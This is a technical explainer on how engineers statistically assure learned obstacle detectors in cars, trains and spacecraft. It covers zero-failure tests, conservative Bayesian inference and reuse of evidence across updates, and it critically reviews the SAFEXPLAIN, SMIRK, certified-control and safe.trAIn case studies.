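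Trials also have to contain the same mixture of conditions as real operation, because even a correctly calculated result applies only to the mixture tested. If half of all real encounters happen at night, and a detector misses 0.1% of obstacles by day and 3% by night, its overall miss probability is 1.55%, well over the limit. If only a tenth of the test encounters take place at night, the detector has a 31% chance of passing the 299-encounter trial. With the correct mixture, its chance would be under 1%.

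A statistical bound on the failure rate also assumes that testers notice every failure. This is simple on a test track, where they know where they put the dummy. In shadow mode, a person the detector missed may leave no trace in its output, so reviewers have to find the miss in the recording. If they find only 80% of misses, a bound of 1% on the misses they find is a bound of 1.25% on all misses.

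False alarms are hard to identify because when a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use the recorded data to simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Whether the braking counts as a false alarm then depends on the simulation.

Incomplete records also affect the human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but 382 once they include an estimate of unreported ones. If a company logs every minor crash and compares its rate with one based on police reports, its cars will look worse relative to human drivers than they are.

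### Starting again after an update

The remaining assumption is that the system stays the same. Strictly, a retrained network is a new system with its own unknown p, and its count of failure-free encounters starts at zero. If a team needs a year to collect its evidence but updates the detector every three months, it will never collect enough for any one version.

Zhao and colleagues suggest one reason to keep counting failure-free operation across updates to the learned part. If a simple safety subsystem without machine learning catches most of the dangerous errors, the vehicle's overall failure rate may stay nearly constant while the learned part changes. This is plausible for small updates. But an update that halves the number of errors could still raise the failure rate if the remaining errors are ones the subsystem misses.

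Developers can also replay old recordings through the new software. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this is common industry practice, and it can spare developers a new road campaign after each software change if they have validated the replay. Replay works less well after a hardware change, because a camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have produced different images. Old recordings also become less relevant as traffic changes.

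If a team retrains a detector on misses from those recordings, a perfect score on the same recordings partly measures memorization, so the team needs new encounters to estimate p.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is a more formal way to use earlier knowledge. An assessor expresses their beliefs about p before the trial as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the results. The assessor can then state directly, for example, that "the probability that this detector meets the limit is 95%".

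With no failures in the data, the required distance depends heavily on the choice of prior. Betschinske and colleagues compare two priors that statisticians often use to express ignorance. A flat prior gives the same distance as the classical formula, 238 million miles in the example above. Jeffreys' prior, which puts more weight on very low rates, reduces it to about 152 million.

Researchers at City, University of London, and elsewhere have developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid such accidental optimism. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method then finds which of the priors that fit those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

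Say an assessor is 90% sure, from design reviews and simulation, that a detector misses at most 0.1% of obstacles. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.1%, so that a good detector is as likely as possible to miss something. It puts the other 10% just above the 1% limit, so that a bad detector is as likely as possible to produce a clean record. After n encounters without a miss, the probability that the detector meets the limit is at least

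0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ).

This reaches 95% at 83 encounters, compared with 299 in the classical test. How much the assessor gains depends on the initial belief:

| Initial belief that the detector misses at most 0.1% | Clean encounters needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor is already 95% sure and needs no trial, so the conclusion depends entirely on whether that initial belief was justified. Bishop and colleagues report that the same reasoning reduces Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million, but only for someone who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than required.

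Few people could defend such a belief about a learned component. Bishop and colleagues themselves cite expensively verified systems that turned out to be very unreliable. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Under conservative inference, a failure also lowers confidence sharply. If no detector of this kind could have a miss probability below 1 in 100,000, a single miss among the 83 encounters cuts the assessor's guaranteed confidence from 95% to about 2%, by Zhao and colleagues' formula. In the worst case, the good detectors are all nearly perfect, so a miss is strong evidence that this detector isn't one of them. Getting back to 95% takes a total of 764 encounters with only that one miss, compared with 473 for the classical test.

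Salako and Muhammad showed that the type of error matters too. In their example, a safety monitor with an extremely strict target makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who distinguishes missed hazards from false alarms needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who counts both simply as failures needs about a thousandth of that, and would wrongly regard the shorter test as conservative. If the assessor can't rule out that one type of error is practically impossible for a good monitor, no number of correct decisions is enough.

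### A shorter promise about the future

Bishop and colleagues propose estimating how long a system can continue to operate while the chance of a mishap stays acceptably low, which is a more modest goal than estimating its lifetime failure rate. They call this period the confidence horizon. Their simplest version starts from a prior probability that the system contains no dangerous design fault. If that probability is 92%, a mishap-free period supports 95% confidence that a further period five times as long will also be mishap-free.

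For a fleet of fixed size, one year without failures would justify five more years of operation. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet uses up the permitted operation sooner, and the further period justified falls to 1.45 times the period since production began. A sudden increase in production shortens it further. Operators can use the calculation to decide how fast to expand the fleet.

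*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies similar reasoning to aircraft. Test flights may support a claim about a few aircraft in their first six months, but they can't support one about the whole life of an aircraft type. Experience from those first six months then supports a claim about the next six with a larger fleet.

It is unreasonable to hold a substantial belief that a neural network that looks for people on a track is completely faultless, and Bishop and colleagues do not assume this of cars on public roads. For early test driving, they offer an approximation based on a belief that the mishap rate is very low but not zero. It holds only for a limited amount of operation, about 100 vehicle-months in their example. If the initial belief is wrong, other road users also bear some of the risk while the evidence accumulates.

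### Carrying evidence across a change

An assessor can use the same methods to treat the old and new versions as two related unknowns. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the old detector meets the limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% doubts don't overlap and add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new detector meets the limit before testing it. A longer record for the old detector could reduce the 5% doubt, but it would not reduce the 10% doubt and may even increase it, because the new version would have to match a detector with an excellent record.

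In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) examined how much evidence from winter driving counts when the same car drives in the same city in summer. They were 90% sure that summer was no worse because difficult scenarios made up 9% of driving, compared with 14% in winter. They report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, adding the winter evidence raised the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to about 90%, where it levelled off.

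Those percentages look slightly too high. Without winter evidence, the least favourable prior consistent with the stated beliefs gives 82.7% after 200 summer scenarios. The paper does not include a proof of its result. The example is more useful as an illustration of how little old evidence may be worth than as a conversion rate for assessors.

It also covers an easy kind of change, since the software stayed the same and weather records could support the belief that conditions had improved. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates in this framework to future work, although earlier papers, including one by Zhao and colleagues, extend conservative inference to new versions of a vehicle. Justifying the belief that the new version is no worse is harder than the mathematics. Retraining a network on images of people at dusk may improve its results at dusk but worsen them in snow.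 Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small software changes can alter a system's behaviour considerably, and they found no standard method for turning knowledge of earlier systems into a prior.

### Ways to need less driving

Engineers can also shorten the test by breaking a rare event into more common ones. Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental review two such decompositions, both in ISO 21448.

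The acceptable rate of needless braking depends on how often it injures someone. Suppose the accepted rate of injuries from needless braking is one per 100 million kilometres. A car that brakes for nothing injures somebody only if another vehicle is close behind, its driver fails to react in time, and the impact is hard enough. If the probabilities are, say, 1 in 5, 1 in 10 and 1 in 2, then only one needless braking in 100 causes an injury. The engineers can therefore accept one needless braking per million kilometres, which reduces the failure-free test distance from 300 million kilometres to 3 million.

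The safety argument now relies on the three probabilities, which may depend on the system itself. For example, a detector that mistakes tail-lights for obstacles will brake mostly in dense traffic, where another vehicle is nearly always close behind, so the first probability would be close to 1 instead of 1 in 5.

The other decomposition starts from the trigger:

rate of dangerous misses = rate of obstacles × probability of a miss per obstacle.

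The safe.trAIn objective already multiplies how often obstacles appear by the probability of missing one, which is why 299 staged encounters can replace centuries of waiting. But both factors are uncertain, and the chances of being wrong about each add up. For 95% confidence in the product, engineers could establish each factor with 97.5% confidence, which raises the number of encounters required without a miss from 299 to 368. They also need an upper bound on how often obstacles appear, and the miss probability must be the same for staged obstacles as for real ones.

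Redundant channels could allow an even larger saving. If two independent detectors each miss 10% of obstacles, they both miss the same one 1% of the time. Engineers can show a 10% limit for each channel with 36 encounters without a miss, again at 97.5% confidence. But if neither channel recognises a person lying flat, and 2% of obstacles are people lying flat, the combined system misses at least 2%. To test directly whether the channels fail together less than 1% of the time, the engineers would again need 299 encounters. The saving therefore depends on the independence argument, and it disappears if they have to prove independence by testing alone.

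The scenario-based risk estimates described in the previous section also reduce the driving needed, because engineers can simulate dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Op den Camp and de Gelder point out that the results are useful only if someone has validated the simulation, including its models of sensors, vehicles and people. Engineers must also choose which versions of a scenario to run. Betschinske and colleagues report that system behaviour does not generally vary smoothly between versions. For example, a car that stops safely for a pedestrian crossing at 4 km/h and at 6 km/h will not necessarily stop for one at 5 km/h.

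The calculated risk leaves out any scenario missing from the list. The zero-failure formula gives an upper limit on how often such scenarios occur. If engineers record 1,000 hours of driving and meet no new type of scenario, they can say with 95% confidence that new types appear no more than about three times per 1,000 hours. That limit is far higher than any acceptable rate of serious crashes, so the unlisted scenarios could add more risk than all the simulated ones.

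**Importance sampling** lets engineers test difficult conditions more often and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 10% of real encounters happen at night, but the engineers run half their 200 tests at night. Each night-time miss then counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of a miss, and each daytime miss as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Four misses at night and none by day give an estimated miss probability of 4 × 0.2 / 200 = 0.4%.

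A single daytime miss would add another 0.9 percentage points and push the estimate over the limit. The method is efficient if the engineers know where the system is weak, but its estimates are very unstable if the system fails in conditions they thought were easy. The engineers also need to know how common each condition is in service, which is feasible for day and night but hard for combinations of road layout, weather, traffic and light. Betschinske and colleagues found importance sampling in simulation studies, but no published use of it to reduce road testing.

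Near misses are much more frequent than crashes. In extreme value analysis, engineers record how close the car comes to a collision, fit a statistical distribution to the most extreme values, and extend it to the point of contact to estimate how often crashes occur. In studies of ordinary driving cited by Betschinske and colleagues, these estimates agreed with accident statistics and needed far less driving than the zero-failure test, but they varied considerably with the measure of closeness that the researchers chose.

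The method assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. This is reasonable for a car that follows others too closely, but doubtful for one whose detector sometimes fails to recognise a person at all. That car may keep a generous distance from every pedestrian it recognises, and so record few near misses before it hits one it doesn't.

Takeovers by safety operators are a popular substitute for near misses, since test fleets have many of them and their rate usually falls over time. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety decisions on that trend, though they find it useful for planning. The rate may fall because the software has improved, but it may also fall because operators have come to trust the software and intervene less, or because the company has moved its cars to easier streets.

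## Case studies run in simulators and on target hardware

Near misses and takeovers come from vehicles already driving on public roads. Engineers first test most safety methods for learned components much earlier, in a simulator or on a bench computer, where they can cause failures whenever they like without hurting anyone.

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, applied one set of methods to a car, a train and a spacecraft. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated the six partners. NAVINFO Europe was responsible for the road case, IKERLAN for the rail case and the space software company AIKO for the space case.

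### One safety pattern for three industries

A safety pattern is a reusable arrangement of components that limits the harm if any one of them fails. The right pattern depends on how much responsibility the network has. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the official report on the project's first 18 months, distinguishes three levels. A network may supply extra information relevant to safety, take part in managing safety, or perform the safety function itself.

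The project's main public demonstration, the Core Demo, used an arrangement in which the network influences decisions but does not make them alone, according to insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). For a spacecraft approaching a satellite, it works roughly like this:

1. Inference: a neural network estimates the satellite's position and orientation from a camera image.
2. Diverse redundancy: the software repeats the estimate with something changed, such as a transformed image, and compares the answers.
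3. Supervision: further checks look for signs that the network's answer is unreliable for this image.
4. Diagnostics: monitoring software watches for faulty sensors, late images and crashed processes.
5. Decision function: this block combines the estimates and warnings into one result, or rejects them.
6. Safety control: a conventional component decides whether the docking may continue and otherwise commands a safe action, such as backing away.

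Diverse redundancy has to deal with both corrupted calculations and misjudged images. Running the same network twice will reveal a memory fault that corrupts one calculation, because the two answers will differ, but if the network misjudges the image, an identical second run will repeat the mistake. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain* describes a software-only method meant to make both kinds of error less likely to cause a failure. The project's image-processing library transforms the input in ways that keep its meaning (SAFEXPLAIN, 2025). If a network places a satellite 20 metres away in one version of an image and 35 metres away in another, at least one answer must be wrong.

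The software can detect a disagreement between two versions or take a majority vote among three. Neither method helps when all the versions make the same mistake, as when the two detectors both overlook a person lying flat.

According to CORDIS, the supervision step consists of three checks. The first is whether the input is unlike the training data, as when a dog appears before a network trained only on people. The second is whether the model can give a reliable answer even if the input is familiar, which matters because a network can fail on familiar images, as Guérin and colleagues warned. The third is whether the image contains enough information, since two objects may overlap so much that nobody could separate them. Some of the tools for these checks are themselves neural networks, so engineers need evidence about the supervisor as well as the model.

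A correct answer can also arrive too late, so engineers estimate a program's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take to run. On a powerful processor, they may have to measure many runs and extrapolate to a time that a run would exceed only with a tiny probability. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) offers a tool for this, and notes that AI functions are much harder to analyse because their run times come from a mixture of distributions. Suppose one run in 1,000 takes 60 milliseconds and the others take about 20. A sample of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no slow run, and an estimate extrapolated from such a sample would be far too low.

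### How real the three cases were

All three case studies are at the first two levels of realism, simulation and target hardware. By March 2024, the partners had moved all three to the NVIDIA Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles.

| Case | Learned task | Surroundings in the trial | Detection and timing figures in the project's public summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Detect lanes and objects | CARLA driving simulator | None |
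| Rail | Find people and obstacles on the track and at the doors | Simulated inputs and outputs | None |
| Space | Estimate a satellite's position and orientation | Simulated approach with injected faults | Every injected anomaly detected; no rates or times |

The automotive case comes closest to testing a complete vehicle. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes a chain of software modules connected to the CARLA driving simulator. One module detects lanes and objects, and another monitors the quality of that perception. A third uses fixed rules to combine this information, issue collision warnings and decide when to brake. A controller then drives the simulated car. Because the car responds to the software's decisions, a perception error can cause a crash. The description does not give the number of scenarios, detections or crashes.

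For the rail case, IKERLAN replaced the equipment around the algorithms with stubs, which are software that imitates missing components. SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) explains that this avoided buying costly devices and rebuilding complex subsystems outside the project's scope. That saving is sensible when testing whether the software fits together, but a stub for the brakes behaves as its programmer expects brakes to behave, so a trial with stubs cannot show that the programmer's expectation is wrong. The partners recognised this problem, and CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* lists a project report on how the stubs in each case might alter the application's behaviour.

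The Core Demo's rail example was yet another function, which insideHPC describes as spotting anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics. Success there would be little evidence of how well a system detects a passenger caught in a door.

The space case study covered rendezvous and docking. According to SAFEXPLAIN's *Towards safely automating space mission operations* (2023), the task is difficult because the images are grey and fairly low in resolution, the light varies, and the background may be black space, the Earth or another object. In the final demonstration, AIKO simulated an approach while adding sensor noise, delaying images and deliberately disturbing the model. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics detected each injected anomaly while the safety control kept assessing whether docking was feasible.

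The demonstration shows that the blocks can run together on an embedded computer and respond to three kinds of disturbance. AIKO concludes that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality", but supporting that conclusion would require much more evidence, starting with the number of runs, the size of the position errors and how often the system raised false alarms. The bench test also did not expose the computer to the radiation and temperature changes it would meet in a flight experiment.

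The partners' statement that the pattern makes systems "safe by construction" depends on whether the safety control has information that the network lacks. If it checks the docking using the network's estimate of the satellite's position, a wrong but plausible estimate can pass every rule. With an independent range sensor, it could detect that the estimate conflicts with the measured range. AIKO mentions redundancy but does not describe an independent measurement of position.

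Other project material makes more modest claims. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), which announces a webinar on the Core Demo, refers to "toy examples" from the three industries, and SAFEXPLAIN (2025) uses the same term for the examples supplied with its software. "Certifiable", in the HiPEAC title, is also a weaker claim than "certified". CORDIS reports a positive assessment of the project's development process. Like Dongfeng's certificate, that assessment concerns how people work, not how often a detector fails.

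The material that other teams can reuse may be the more durable result. It includes the software and exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which sets out scenarios for automotive, rail and space. A railway supplier could use the catalogue as a starting point for its own tests.

### SMIRK, a braking system with a published safety case

SMIRK, a Swedish demonstrator that brakes a car when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, also ran only in a simulator. Its developers published the code, the images, the test results and a complete safety case for its learned component. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) stress that nobody should ever use the system in a real vehicle.

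They built the safety case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Define what the learned component contributes to the safety of the whole system.
2. Turn that contribution into requirements that engineers can measure.
3. Collect and check the data.
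4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on data that played no part in training.
6. Integrate it into the system and test the result.

Each stage ends with an argument template, which the developers fill with their own evidence. An instruction to identify pedestrians in their correct position may become a rule that the box drawn around each pedestrian must be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that fits. For SMIRK, the process produced 34 items of documentation and evidence.

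AMLAS does not set an acceptable level of risk; Hawkins and colleagues expect experts or regulators to do that. SMIRK's developers took one of their main targets, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and used their simulator to check that it was workable. The safety case can therefore show that SMIRK meets its targets, but not that a car meeting them would have an acceptable residual risk.

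SMIRK's operational design domain is extremely narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead and clean sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

Within this domain, SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit in less than four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian at that spot. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. Autoencoders reconstruct familiar things better than unfamiliar ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the object does not resemble the training data. In that case, SMIRK does not brake. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, later images cannot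 reverse the decision.

The monitor protects against needless braking but may suppress necessary braking. The developers accepted this because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but can hardly prevent the system from braking needlessly. A driverless vehicle would have no such fallback, so the same monitor would be much harder to justify.

An independent team tested the network on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had not used. The monitor's effect was large in both directions:

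| Measure | Network alone | With the monitor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m, per image | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) | 7% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% or 3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The monitor corrected this, but it removed only 307 false detections within 80 metres and added 2,762 missed pedestrians, about nine for every false detection removed. The last row has two limits because Borg and colleagues state the requirement as 1% but test it against 3%. With the monitor, the system meets only the 3% limit.

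A male road worker accounted for 92% of the additional misses. He was one of three figures in the test images, along with a woman in business clothes and a child, and neither network had seen any of them in training. The results for male pedestrians therefore cover only the road worker, and the number of times he was missed rose from 54 to 2,600. Since the three figures appeared about equally often, the monitored system missed him in roughly 9% of the images that showed him within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit that it meets on average.

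The monitor probably treated the worker as an unfamiliar object because nobody in the training images wore work clothes. Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome group and confirmed that SMIRK met its requirements for them, but they do not report the same check for the worker. More varied training images might solve the problem, but the team would then need a new figure for the test.

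Tests of the complete system did not reveal that the monitor wrongly rejected the road worker. The team reduced 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values, then repeated them with small random changes. The road worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, which gave eight runs. If the monitor wrongly rejected him in 9% of encounters, there would still be a 47% chance that all eight runs succeeded.

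SMIRK started braking immediately after the radar alert in all 25 original scenarios, but two ended in a collision. These still counted as passes because the requirement was only to begin braking. In one, the pedestrian was only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before hitting them. In the other, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before the collision.

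The short distance does not fully explain the second result. The closing speed was about 19 metres per second, which left the car about one second to brake. Hard braking in that time should have cut its speed by several metres per second. The radar may have raised the alarm late. The test would not have shown this, because it measured the delay from the alarm to the braking.

SMIRK never braked for the cones, cubes and other simple shapes in its scenarios. Its image analysis took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 51.6, within the limit of 100. These times were measured on Python code running with the simulator, so they don't show how fast SMIRK would run on a car's own computer.

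The developers acknowledged that their simulator contains only what a script puts there, so the network saw very few examples of objects other than pedestrians. They had to add images of a cylinder before the network could tell people from simple shapes. The monitor worked so badly at close range that they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. All pedestrians shared one radar signature and all shapes another, which may have made the two groups easier to distinguish than real objects. Members of the team had previously found that similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators.

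### A checker that carries the safety argument

SMIRK's safety argument depends on two learned components, the detector and the monitor. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes an architecture that keeps learned components out of the safety argument. It relies on answers often being much easier to check than to find, as with a crossword.

The goal is a monitor that is simple enough to verify, steps in only when necessary, and catches dangers across a wide range of conditions. A monitor that interprets the scene on its own can hardly do all three. In falling snow, for example, a simple monitor either stops for snowflakes or ignores too much, and one sophisticated enough to avoid both errors is too complex to verify.

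In certified control, the main controller must prove that each action is safe. To continue driving, it selects readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and submits them as a certificate. Each reading shows that nothing blocked the pulse before the point where it was reflected. The controller leaves out readings that it attributes to snow. The monitor checks that the submitted points all lie beyond the stopping distance, reach the edges of the lane, and are close enough together that no large obstacle could fit between them.

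If the controller mistakes a branch for snow and omits it, the certificate has a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. When they altered the controller to filter out the cables, the monitor stopped the car. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and the team could verify it by hand.

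The guarantee still assumes that the lidar and brakes work. A tall, very thin object can fit between the lidar points, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A faulty controller may also fail to produce a valid certificate on an empty road, and the resulting stop can itself be dangerous.

The software company CLEARSY adapted the idea for the International Union of Railways. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that safety "relies solely on the controller", meaning the conventional checker. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) describes the proof of concept. A neural network uses an image from one camera to propose where the clear track runs. The checker then searches an image from a second camera for rails along that path. It confirms that the rails are parallel, 1,435 millimetres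 apart, and have plausible curves and slopes, and it calculates how far they extend. If it cannot confirm a path, it reports a clear distance of zero.

The main safety property is that the reported distance must always be shorter than the actual clear distance, so that the train can stop before the first obstacle. Henon derives this from four conditions:

- Any path the checker accepts is really clear.
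- The formulas for calculating distance are correct.
- The code implements them without errors.
- The code runs on dependable hardware.

Railway engineers have established ways to demonstrate the last three. The first is a claim about the world, which Henon supports by arguing that only a clear track can look like two parallel lines at that spacing in front of the train.

This is a good defence against many mistakes by the network. If it proposes a path along a footpath or through a parked lorry, the checker will not find rails there. But visible rails do not prove that the space between them is empty. Suppose a camera is mounted 2.5 metres above the middle of the track, and an adult 1.75 metres tall and half a metre wide is standing between the rails 100 metres ahead. The camera can see the rails on either side of the person up to about 287 metres away, where the person's body starts to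 hide them. The checker could therefore confirm 287 metres of clear track when only 100 metres are clear.

A child 1.2 metres tall in the same place would not hide any part of the rails, because the relevant lines of sight pass over the child's head. A person standing just outside one rail would not hide the rails either, although the train is wide enough to hit them. Henon describes no check of the space between or beside the rails, so the first condition fails in these cases even if the checker works as designed.

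Jackson and colleagues' monitor avoids this gap because it requires evidence for the whole cross-section of the lane. A railway version could require evidence for the full width and height of the train. That would probably need lidar or another depth sensor, and Henon expects a real system to combine several sensors.

The network learned from 650 images generated with a train-driving game and reached an accuracy of about 90%. With a sound checker, many of its errors would cause delays rather than danger, because the train would stop when it had no confirmed path. Henon presents the result as a proof of concept and notes that cameras without zoom measure poorly at long range.

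### What injected faults can prove

AIKO's disturbances and the altered controller in the scale-model car are examples of fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault to see how the system reacts. It suits rare failures, such as a camera breaking during a docking, because waiting for them to occur naturally is impractical. A successful test shows that the monitor reacts to the injected fault at the tested strength, and that its warning reaches the component that has to act on it.

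If engineers inject 300 randomly chosen faults of the kinds on their list and the monitor detects them all, they can say with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula, that it misses no more than about 1% of such faults. But if one dangerous error in ten is of a kind not on the list, the monitor could still miss almost 11% of all dangerous errors. Injecting another thousand faults from the same list would barely change that figure.

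The strength of the faults also matters. A monitor will usually detect an image full of noise, but moderate noise may cause errors in the network without triggering a warning. Engineers can look for this dangerous range by gradually increasing the noise and recording when the network's error becomes unacceptable and when the monitor first reacts. They also need to count false alarms in fault-free runs and time the monitor's response. If a spacecraft is approaching its target at 10 centimetres per second, a warning that takes 20 seconds leaves it two metres less room to back away.

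Fault injection gives stronger evidence when it accompanies a formal argument. The altered controller was only one example of a fault. Jackson and colleagues also used an automated solver to check, for sets of up to 100 lidar points, that any certificate passing the monitor's tests rules out a large obstacle within the stopping distance. This result holds however the controller produced the certificate, so it covers bugs nobody anticipated. It does not cover larger sets of points or errors in the assumptions about sensors and obstacles.

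SMIRK missed the road worker although all its components were intact, and the rail checker would report a false clear distance even with both cameras working properly. Injecting noise, delays or damaged weights would not have exposed either problem. To find such weaknesses, engineers have to vary the scene, placing people of different sizes and in different clothing in every position where the vehicle could hit them.

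## Building a safety case for a driverless regional train

Testing with people of every size in every position requires many images, and public railway datasets contain few suitable ones. The safe.trAIn partners recorded some of their own, then tried to turn the test results into a safety case that an independent assessor could examine. Siemens led the project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and involved 16 organisations, including three TÜV inspection companies.

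Siemens Mobility drove a vehicle fitted with sensors towards dummies of people and cars on a railway company's site in Berlin-Spandau. The partners labelled the recordings and added computer-generated images. Their "virtual test field" software loaded both, ran the detector on them and calculated its scores. The trials therefore reached the level of recorded field data, with staged scenes. No train drove itself, so the trials could show whether the detector reported a dummy, but not whether a train would have stopped for it. Meller and colleagues explain that test runs in regular rail traffic would have been limited and would have taken great effort. They aimed for a safety case that showed how the procedure works, not a complete one.

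### The detector under test

The system uses several neural networks. One marks the track in the camera image so that the software can calculate the space the train is about to pass through. Others detect people, and another, built on foundation models (large networks trained in advance on broad data), detects large obstacles. An object in the danger zone, in or right beside the train's path, triggers an immediate reaction. If an object is in the surrounding warning zone, the system prepares to react, and it only monitors objects further out. The railway operator would supply lists of objects that do and do not require a reaction.

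A fusion component combines detections from the different sensors. Suppose two independent detectors each miss 5% of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 2% of clear scenes. If either one can stop the train, misses fall to 0.25% but false alarms rise to about 4%. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 0.04% but misses rise to almost 10%. Meller and colleagues mixed the two rules to balance safety against punctuality. Röhrig, who assessed the project for TÜV Rheinland, found it unclear whether combining the components improved overall performance.

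### Twenty-two concerns

Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), in *Safe.trAIn*, note that no concrete standard or established development process existed for a learned perception system. The partners therefore built their argument around a list of known weaknesses of machine learning, which they call the "landscape of AI safety concerns". Schnitzer and colleagues describe the method in four steps:

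1. List the concerns that apply to the use case.
2. Split each concern into goals that are specific enough to measure or review.
3. Give each goal a verifiable requirement, which the evidence either meets or fails.
4. Apply tests and countermeasures throughout the life of the model until it meets every requirement.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, name 22 concerns for the regional train and explain how the project dealt with each:

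| Treatment | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Measurements on the trained model | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Checks of the data | Discriminative bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation; inappropriate splitting into training and test sets |
| Reviews, defined processes and documents | ODD specification; performance requirements; development documentation; transparency to stakeholders; untrustworthy data sources; missing understanding of the data; poor model design |
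| Established software practice and system tests | Integration; hardware; operational data |
| Mitigation not shown | Gap between synthetic and real data; corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| Assumed irrelevant | Concept drift |

The authors identified a suitable method for 17 of the 22 concerns, which is a weaker result than a detector passing 17 tests. For problems with operational data, for example, they propose testing on a dedicated track or in shadow mode. The Spandau recordings provide some evidence of this kind, but every scene in them was staged.

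Some requirements also depend entirely on human judgement. To rule out poor model design, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that at least *n* independent experts approve the documented reasons for each choice. Each project must set *n* according to how critical the application is.

### Lack of robustness, step by step

Schnitzer and colleagues apply the method to the track detector. A robust detector keeps performing well when conditions change, for example when dust settles on the lens. Robustness matters here because an error in locating the track can lead the system to wrongly place a person outside the danger zone, even if another network has recognised them.

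The team split the concern into three goals:

- Show that deliberate attacks on the network are not relevant to this use case.
- Show that the detector is robust enough under the difficult conditions in the ODD.
- Search for unknown weaknesses and find none.

They met the first goal by argument. The project's risk analysis had judged it extremely unlikely that anyone would craft images to fool the train, and researchers still disagree about how useful it is to harden a network against such images. The corresponding requirement is for a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways to approve this reasoning.

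For the second goal, they derived six groups of conditions from the ODD: sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects, and geometric changes such as a tilted view. Real images of all these conditions are scarce, so engineers alter ordinary images, for instance by reducing brightness and contrast. This gives a test set Dᵢ for each condition i. The requirement is

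PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every i,

where PI is a performance indicator and vᵢ is the lowest acceptable score.

They chose intersection over union as the indicator. It is the number of pixels in both the real track and the predicted track, divided by the number in either. If the real track covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900, of which 800 are correct, the score is 800 / 1,100, or about 0.73. If the score for dim light falls below its threshold, the engineers might add dim images to the training set, retrain the network, and test again.

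The third goal has a similar requirement. Engineers look for changes to an image that unexpectedly confuse the network, collect them in another test set, and require a minimum score on it. Passing shows that the network can handle the weaknesses they found, but it can't show that they found them all, which the goal requires.

### Where the threshold comes from

Schnitzer and colleagues give no value for any vᵢ. They say a team of safety, AI and railway experts should set each one, considering how likely the condition is and how severe the consequences could be. They also warn that a fixed threshold for one component could create false confidence, because its effect on the whole train's safety may be unclear.

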